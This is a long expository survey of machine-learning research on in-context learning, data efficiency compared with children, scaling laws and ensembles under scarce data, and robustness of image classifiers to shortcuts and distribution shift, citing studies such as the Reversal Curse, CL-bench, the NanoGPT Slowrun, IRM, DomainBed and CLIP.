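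Random labels are easy to ignore, however. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" throughout the prompt. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. The largest ones followed the examples, so their accuracy, scored by the usual meanings, fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. They could also learn to use unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". A model that follows a reversed rule has learned from the prompt which label goes with which kind of text, although it still relies on its existing ability to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

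Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found both behaviours in small transformers trained on regression problems. With few training tasks, a model treated a new problem as if it were one it had already seen. Above a certain number of tasks, it could solve new ones almost as well as the best general method. The finding supports both views, since the same network can recognise or learn depending on how varied its training was. A language model answers trivia questions mostly by recognition and relies more on learning for the word puzzles, although Brown and colleagues could not rule out that similar puzzles occurred in the training text.

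### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A model can often use information in its prompt more flexibly than information it has acquired through fine-tuning. The best-known demonstration is *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictional people. Some statements gave a description first, such as "the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and then a name, Uriah Hawthorne. For these, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt instead.

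The failure may occur because the training loss rewards predicting the name after the description, but not the description after the name. People also learn many associations better in one direction, but they seldom fail so completely in the other.

The problem was milder for knowledge learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. These results are for 2023 models, and the problem does not arise when the training data states a fact in both orders.

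Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented sets of facts, some with nonsense words so that pretraining could not help, and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash either in one long prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model solved the reversal problems almost perfectly when the facts were in its prompt, but did badly after fine-tuning. It was also generally better at simple logical deductions when the facts were in the prompt. Prompting was not always better, and fine-tuning managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

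One remedy uses in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. Given the facts in its prompt, the model generates statements that follow from them, including the reversed statements. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data closed much of the gap. This takes more computing but requires no new facts from outside.

None of these experiments tested people on the same material. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same ranking to learn. The ranking ordered five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by invented skill at chess. Participants saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair always appeared in the same order. They were then tested on 40 statements covering all ten pairs in both orders. Eight had appeared in training, eight reversed a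 trained pair, and the other 24 required combining several facts.

The 72 human participants went through the eight training statements 20 times. Three open models with 67 to 70 billion weights learned the statements by fine-tuning, and in a separate experiment the same models were given them five times in the prompt. When learning from the prompt, the models passed 90% accuracy on the training statements within two repetitions. People took ten repetitions on average, and fine-tuning took 35.

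People then scored 90% on the test when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as expected, and 86% when it put Presley first. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. They were perfect on the old statements but at chance on the reversed ones. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning but worse than people, and the unexpected ranking lowered its accuracy more than theirs on some of the combined facts.

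The human averages exclude 18 people who had not learned the training statements well enough, whereas every model had learned them, so the averages somewhat overstate how well people did. Even so, people and models differed greatly in how they used the statements they knew. Many participants had mentally combined the separate statements into one ranked list without being told to, and they scored about ten percentage points higher than the others. Llama 3.1, one of the models, had not made such a list itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its prompt. The models date from 2024, before reasoning models were common, and a current reasoning model might well write the list itself.

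### Learning new rules from long documents

A prompt can now hold a whole manual or legal code, so the harder test of in-context learning is whether a model can learn unfamiliar material and apply it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 1,899 tasks on 500 documents or collections of data. Experts invented much of the material, including a legal system for a fictional country and new programming languages, and altered or chose the rest so that models were unlikely to know it. Without the material, one model solved under 1% of the tasks.

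In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to call a function that overrides the safety checks. The manual in the prompt contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative omitted the airspace clearance request that the manual requires and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. More reasoning helped only a little, as GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% at low reasoning effort. Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work in a simulated environment, averaging about 12%. They did better when applying rules stated in a document. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document, 62% misapplied something, and many did both.

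These scores would be higher under more lenient marking. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer must meet all of them. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the success rate on single requirements is probably lower than 92%, but a low solving rate doesn't mean that a model learned almost nothing. The main results also include no human score for comparison.

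*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes an audit of the requirements which suggests that the markers rarely expect things no reader could know. Of the requirements checked, 95.5% could be traced to the task or the document, most of them to explicit statements, and only 0.4% could not be derived at all.

Scores had risen modestly by September 2026. The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reported top scores of 27.6% for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The comparison left out the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show the best that AI could do at the time.

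The team also tested whether training could improve the skill. They took 3,515 public documents and changed names and figures, renumbered sections and reordered lists so that a model could not answer from memory. Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, wrote answers to questions about the altered documents, and the team kept only the questions it answered much better with the document than without. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above Qwen3.8's 23.9%.

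Much of this gain could be local generalisation in Chollet's sense, because the training documents covered 16 of the benchmark's 18 subject areas. On CL-bench Life, a related test built from chats, personal records and drafts, the same model improved less, from 8.4% to 13.8%. But it also got better at following instructions and reading long texts on other benchmarks, so it learned more than the format of one test.

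*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four models, including Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, on the 405 tasks in CL-bench Life. When answering directly, the models solved 14.6% of the tasks on average. They met 81% of the requirements whose wording mostly appeared in the user's final request, but 67% of the others, which they had to gather from earlier messages or the material itself. In one conversation, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with standard chess notation. Two turns later the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models answer in that notation.

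Making the model list the user's requirements and the facts it needs before answering, then check its draft against them, raised the average to 21.0%. Most of the gain on GPT-6-Luna came from the steps before the answer. The models could make better use of the text in the prompt than they did without these instructions, much as Llama could use a ranked list that it had not made.

Anything learned in this way lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt. Developers can extend this learning by saving notes for later sessions, distilling the context into the weights, or training briefly on examples of the task. Keeping earlier experience in the prompt is a strong alternative while there is room for it. On *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tasks in which lessons from earlier problems help with later ones, this approach outperformed systems designed to manage a model's memory, though agents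 often failed to reuse what they had found.

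## Training a language model on as much text as a child hears

Language models can learn from a short prompt because they are pretrained on far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Several researchers have estimated how much more, and others have tried to train models on amounts closer to what a child hears.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month. At that rate the child hears 60 million words by the age of five and about 200 million by 20. Regular reading could raise the second figure to 400 million. In a home with little talk, the total by 20 may be only 30 million.

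Language models of the time had trained on up to several trillion tokens. Frank estimated that they received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. Even a child who hears relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of text produced at best incoherent continuations and showed no in-context learning.

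The gap has since widened. In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumed that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion to 200 trillion tokens is 50,000 to a million times the human figure.

### Is the comparison fair?

Sample efficiency is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, but these ratios compare learners at different levels of skill. A leading model has learned some law, medicine and chemistry, along with dozens of human and programming languages, and no adult knows all of that. Frank added that models usually face complex reasoning tests, while children get simple tasks and plenty of help. He still expected a gap under equal testing, because adults, who have heard far less language,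 pass most of the tests used on models.

Prior knowledge also complicates the comparison, as it did with Frostbite. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people rely on it by disguising the objects in a simple video game. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the disguised version. The ratio is arguably ill-defined because it depends on whether evolution and childhood count as training.

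Patel replied that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining. By his figures, the human genome is 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People still learn them reliably, which suggested to him that people have a better way of learning. He considered it fundamental that models generalise much worse than people.

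The genome is too small to store a set of trained weights, but a short description can still be a powerful prior. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested some compact priors of this kind by training models, before they saw any ordinary text, on patterns that short programs can generate without limit, such as correctly nested brackets and grids whose cells change according to a hidden rule. When added to the usual training, this stage helped models that then saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by one billion tokens. When both stages shared a fixed amount of computing, the patterns never did better than more training on natural text, even when the extra text was a repeat of the same 100 million tokens.

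The models also forgot much of what they had learned from the patterns once training on text began. These experiments covered only a few kinds of artificial data, and none has yet proved to be a low-compute substitute for evolution, though a better prior may exist.

A child also takes in more than words. Patel estimated that sight, sound and the other senses would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to between a hundred and ten thousand. He countered that blind or deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, and said that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence about sensory experience as a whole, since a blind child still touches things, moves around and learns what their actions do.

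Another difference Frank mentions is that much of a child's language comes from conversation. Adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does, whereas web text doesn't adapt to what the model has learned.

Patel's last reply is that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, while models need large amounts of new data for each added skill even after pretraining. This comparison doesn't depend on how one counts the data a person receives in childhood.

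### Would a larger model need less text?

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel guessed that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so size might explain the gap. The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. It gives the most that size alone could save:

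1. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N·D. The best way to spend a fixed amount is the point at which a 1% increase in N lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in D, so a·A/Nᵃ = b·B/Dᵇ.
2. At that point the size term, A/Nᵃ, is b/a times the data term, B/Dᵇ. Together they come to (1 + b/a)·B/Dᵇ.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. It reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a)·B/Dᵇ.
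4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit in 2024 and re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the answer to about 7. Patel rounded the answer to 10. An infinitely large model would therefore close the gap by about one of its five or six orders of magnitude.

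The calculation assumes that the original model divided its computing optimally between size and data, at around 20 tokens per weight. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers now often use 2,000 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For such a model, the same formula with the published exponents gives a saving of about 200 times instead of 8.5, which would still leave a gap of thousands.

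The formula may also be unreliable when text is scarce. Because it adds its terms together, a shortage of data should harm small and large models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the shortage harmed larger models more when models were trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. Increasing size alone would therefore help less than the formula implies.

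### The BabyLM challenge

In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, entrants train language models on about as many words as a child hears, either 10 million or 100 million. The training text includes transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers test the models mainly on grammar and language understanding.

The best design in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented easy material first, but most gained little from it. In 2024 the winner combined next-word prediction with filling in blanks. No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, which is some evidence against the sensory explanation, although still pictures are a poor imitation of a child's experience. The organisers also found that entries using more computing generally scored higher. For 2025 they limited training to ten passes through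 the data and added a track in which models could learn by interacting with a teacher.

The results suggest that learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words. They provide much less evidence about reasoning or knowledge, which make up only a small part of the tests.

### Getting more from repeated text

Commercial laboratories have their own reason to care about scarce data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate for a human childhood.

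The obvious approach is to train on the same text many times. At first this helps almost as much as new text would, but eventually the model overfits. It memorises peculiarities of its training text, and its loss on unseen text rises. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, enlarging the model also led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Regularisation is the general name for methods that discourage memorising. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes several, including dropout, which switches off random units during training so that they can't rely on particular partners. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

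w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·(the usual update),

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. A weight that helps to predict many different sentences keeps being pushed back up. A weight that is useful only for one odd sentence receives little support and fades.

The usual strength of weight decay is λ = 0.1, but 3.2 worked best for the two largest models. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight that the training data does not reinforce keeps 90% of its value after 1,000 steps at λ = 0.1, but only 4% at λ = 3.2. With the stronger decay, larger models again had lower loss than smaller ones. A curve fitted to the losses levels off at 3.43 as models grow. By that curve, the model with 1.4 billion weights was within 0.04 of the limit, so a larger model could reduce the loss only slightly.

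Kim and colleagues went further with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and combined their predictions. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, while a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.2)/2, or 0.92. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 in both sentences and lowers the loss to 0.69, but it wouldn't lower the loss if the two models made the same mistakes.

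It is less certain why models trained on the same text should make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who argued that data often contain several features, each enough for a good prediction. A single network tends to rely on one of them, and which one varies between independently trained networks. This would also explain the surprising finding that the best members for a large ensemble had weaker weight decay and more passes through the text than a model meant to be used alone, so each one overfitted more.

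An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With settings chosen for ensembles, the limit fell from 3.43 to 3.27. Combining larger models in larger ensembles lowered it further, and Kim and colleagues estimated that ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. That figure compares extrapolated limits, so no actual model achieved it. They also trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

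Hiding parts of the text also helps. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token from both the normal text and a copy with random tokens blanked out, which makes it harder to recognise a memorised passage. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs an open competition on this problem, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computing, and the entry with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by March 2026 an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times the data.

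Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9 in June. Their main idea was to get many ensemble members from a few training runs:

1. They raise the learning rate sharply, which moves the model away from its current solution, and then lower it over two passes through the text until the model settles into another.
2. They save a copy of the model and repeat the cycle. The largest experiment had five runs of 96 cycles, giving 480 copies after 960 passes in total.
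3. After the first few cycles, each new model also learns to imitate the copy before it. That copy's probabilities for the wrong tokens contain information about which words are similar, which the text alone gives only indirectly.
4. A small set of held-out text determines how much weight each copy's prediction receives.

When Mandal and colleagues reduced an ensemble to eight copies in this way, only two of them were among the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six had higher losses on their own but corrected errors that the rest had in common.

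The multiplier comes from a reference curve, which gives the losses of a standard model trained on different amounts of text. The standard model had a loss of 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion, so the final ensemble's loss of 2.987 corresponds to about 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times 100 million. However, the reference is rather easy to beat when there is little text. A single Slowrun model had a loss of 3.365 after four ordinary passes, about the same as the standard model with 400 million tokens, which gives a factor of about four before any ensembling.

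Even the best ensemble scored low by current standards. It correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, against about 25% for guessing, and 68% of questions about everyday physical situations, against 50% for guessing. A person who has heard 100 million words would do far better on both.

### Much larger models on fixed data

In the autumn of 2026 researchers worked out how these methods should change with scale. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, had added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula:

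P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ,

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. With one pass the penalty is zero. It grows with further passes, and it grows faster than in proportion to a model's size relative to its data.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) showed that recipes based on this formula could fail at large compute budgets because they kept weight decay fixed. On 100 million tokens, the predicted loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as the budget grew. Adjusting weight decay to the model's size and the number of passes over the data, and adding ensembles, brought the loss below 3.20 with ten times the compute, and it was still falling.

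Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) argued in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that language models are far too small for their data. If each connection in the brain counts as one weight, a person has 500,000 weights for every token of language, while the Chinchilla rule gives a model one weight for every 20 tokens. For 5 trillion tokens and a very large budget, the paper's formula recommends about 7,000 times as many weights as Chinchilla's, spread across an ensemble of models.

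This partly answers Patel, whose calculation covers one larger model trained in a single pass and so doesn't limit what ensembles or repeated passes could achieve. But there is little evidence at the scale of 5 trillion tokens, where the formula is applied, because the experiments behind it used at most 400 million distinct tokens, 12,500 times fewer. Nobody knows, either, whether a connection in the brain is equivalent to a weight in a model.

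*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the number of examples processed together at each training step also affects how much repetition is useful. It warned that its results might not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and are common among leading models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do.

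The approach seems to work outside language. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, applied nearly the same recipe to chemical formulas, DNA and crystal structures. The table shows their results beside those for text. The multipliers have different baselines, so they cannot be multiplied together.

| Work | Distinct training data | Worth how many times the data | Compared with |
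|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens of text | 5.17 | Ordinary training with tuned repetition, at the estimated limit of both |
| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million tokens of text | About 1.3 | Models that already use strong weight decay |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million tokens of text | 10 | The Slowrun's standard model |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens of text | 12.9 | The Slowrun's standard model |
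| Satheesh and colleagues | Molecules | Up to 56 | An established recipe for molecules |
| Satheesh and colleagues | DNA and crystals | Up to 24 | Established recipes for each |

For text, the largest of these gains is a little over one order of magnitude.

### Data made to order

Leading laboratories have mostly responded to the gap by obtaining better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Newer collections reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small, the tests were fairly easy, and the comparison could not include the laboratories' unpublished methods. The study also measured savings in computing, and a method that saves computing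 may not save data.

Laboratories pay experts to write data for post-training. Patel's essay describes job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply this work. The companies want lawyers to write realistic company filings, consultants to produce market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. For each skill, at least hundreds of people write example answers, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon.

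He regards reinforcement learning as another way to produce data, since the model learns to predict its own successful attempts much as it learned to predict web text in pretraining. This is a simplification, because common methods also make failed attempts less likely, but it explains why expert examples remain necessary. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce none. Expert examples can raise the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

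A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. In his interview, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the field, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models resemble a more extreme version of the first. This would explain why models can excel in tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

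Patel finds further support in how quickly open models catch up with leading ones, which takes about four months by one estimate he cites. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they can't see its training methods. If the methods were the main advantage, he argues, catching up should take longer. Published research and staff who change employers could also explain part of their speed.

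### When inefficient training pays

Inefficient learning can still be a good investment. A model can train on all the public code on GitHub, which is more than a person could ever read. One trained model can then serve every customer, while a person can work on only one project at a time. If a training run costs a billion dollars and the model handles a billion sessions, training adds one dollar to the cost of each session.

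Patel accepts this argument for common tasks, which companies can add to the training data in advance. He doubts that it covers jobs that regularly bring up new problems, such as software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. He leaves for a later essay the question of whether models can find one while still learning so inefficiently themselves.

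## Image classifiers outside their training conditions

Even a system with plenty of data learns only about the conditions its data cover. Researchers have studied this limit most closely in image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph. The usual training set is ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012, classified 56.5% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, and by 2018 the best network reached 82.9%.

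### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether ImageNet scores would hold on new photographs of the same kind in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected pictures from about the same years on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that was ImageNet's source. Online workers then followed the original instructions to select the ones that showed the right object. On the resulting test of 10,000 photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

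One suspicion was that researchers had reused the old test for so long that their designs had come to suit its particular pictures. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and better networks lost slightly less. Their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The choice of pictures mattered much more. Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. On average, networks scored 2.1 points above their original results when the test used only the pictures with the highest frequencies, and 11.8 points below when it was meant to match the old test's frequencies.

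Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured frequency depends partly on chance. Suppose a new Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both measure 75%. Most Flickr candidates are less clear than that, so the Flickr picture's measurement is probably too high. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear pictures, so the ImageNet picture's measurement is probably too low. Matching the measurements therefore selects harder Flickr pictures. New measurements and a correction for this effect left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, so the networks had coped with new photographs from the same source better than it first seemed.

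### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

Deliberately changing the conditions lowers accuracy far more. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), nearly 6,000 online workers photographed household objects in their own homes, using an app that randomly chose the room, the object's rotation and the camera position. The 50,000 resulting pictures show things such as a chair on its side or a teapot in a bathroom. ImageNet includes 113 of the 313 object classes. On those classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects.

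Accuracy varied by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms for an object, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. Retraining the last layer of one network on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 45%, but 64 pictures per class brought it only to 50%.

Some of the drop has another cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the test for making the networks label whole scenes, which often contain several objects. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that showing the networks the object in isolation substantially reduced the drop.

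### Texture, grass and other shortcuts

People recognise a chair on its side largely by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks also rely on shape. They used software to give the object in one picture the surface of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, 22.1%. All the networks had correctly recognised the original objects and textures, so the difference was in which cue they relied on.

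Texture is an example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. A made-up case shows why training favours such rules:

1. A network learns to tell cows from camels using equal numbers of photographs from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%.
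2. Some animals are partly hidden, so judging by shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time in both countries.
3. Over all the photographs, "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right 85% of the time. It gives a lower loss than the shape rule, so gradient descent moves towards it.
4. A test on further photographs from the same countries gives no warning, because the background rule scores 85% there too.
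5. In a third country, only 10% of the cows stand on grass and 10% of the camels on sand. The background rule is now right 10% of the time, while the shape rule is still right 75% of the time.

Real systems have failed in this way. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animals at those ten places and 41% at nine new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new places.

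### Training against shortcuts

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that a shortcut stops working. To discourage reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A network trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals. It was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, though not blur. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both versions and then fine-tuning on the originals raised it to 76.7%. Data augmentation only works if developers know which shortcut to remove.

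Distributionally robust training changes the loss instead. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and train the network to do well on whichever group has the highest loss:

choose the weights θ that minimise max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), … , Lₘ(θ)),

where L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses of the m groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried it on photographs of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

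At first, the new loss made less difference than Sagawa and colleagues had hoped, because a large network can memorise all its training pictures. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the worst group no longer stands out. They therefore stopped training early, which raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.0%. Using a much stronger penalty on large weights instead raised it to 84.6%. The method still requires someone to identify the groups in advance.

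Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only data from several environments, such as the two countries. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the network into a part Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise R₁(w∘Φ) + R₂(w∘Φ) + … ,

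on condition that w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e separately. In words, the features must predict well, and the same classifier must be the best one for them everywhere. Finding such features exactly is too hard, so in practice IRM fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over environments of Rₑ(Φ) + λ·[slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1]².

The slope is zero if making all the network's outputs slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the cow example, a network that uses only the background gives "cow" a probability of 85% on grass. The correct probability is 80% in the first country and 90% in the second, so the network is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. The slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, and squaring them prevents them from cancelling. A network that uses shape gives 75%, which is correct in both countries,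 so it has no penalty. Its ordinary loss, summed over the two countries, is 1.12 compared with 0.85 for the background network, but its total is lower once λ exceeds about 20.

Arjovsky and colleagues built the same problem from MNIST digits, with colour as the misleading clue and the same percentages. Accuracy in the third environment was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM, close to the 75% maximum possible without using colour.

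### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared these methods more fairly in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, although both had worked on IRM. Their software, DomainBed, covers nine training methods and seven datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. Every method had the same network designs, data augmentation and number of attempts to find good settings, and the comparison involved training 45,900 networks in total.

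Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for distributionally robust training and 67.2% for the best method. Even on the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over all three environments. IRM did better, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose the settings using pictures from the test domain, which a developer facing unknown conditions would not have.

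*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties interfere with learning the task itself, which lowers accuracy everywhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed to the more basic difficulty that each method assumes a particular property stays the same between domains, which nobody can check before seeing the new domain. They also asked why a network that has seen only photographs should recognise cartoons, when collecting some labelled cartoons would be the easiest solution in practice.

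### CLIP and the range of its training data

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network turns each picture into an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of every class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the closest. The descriptions act like the prototypes in a prototypical network, so CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet pictures.

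The table compares OpenAI's results for the largest CLIP model with those for ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same accuracy on the original test.

| Test | Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | The new test by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in random positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
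| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
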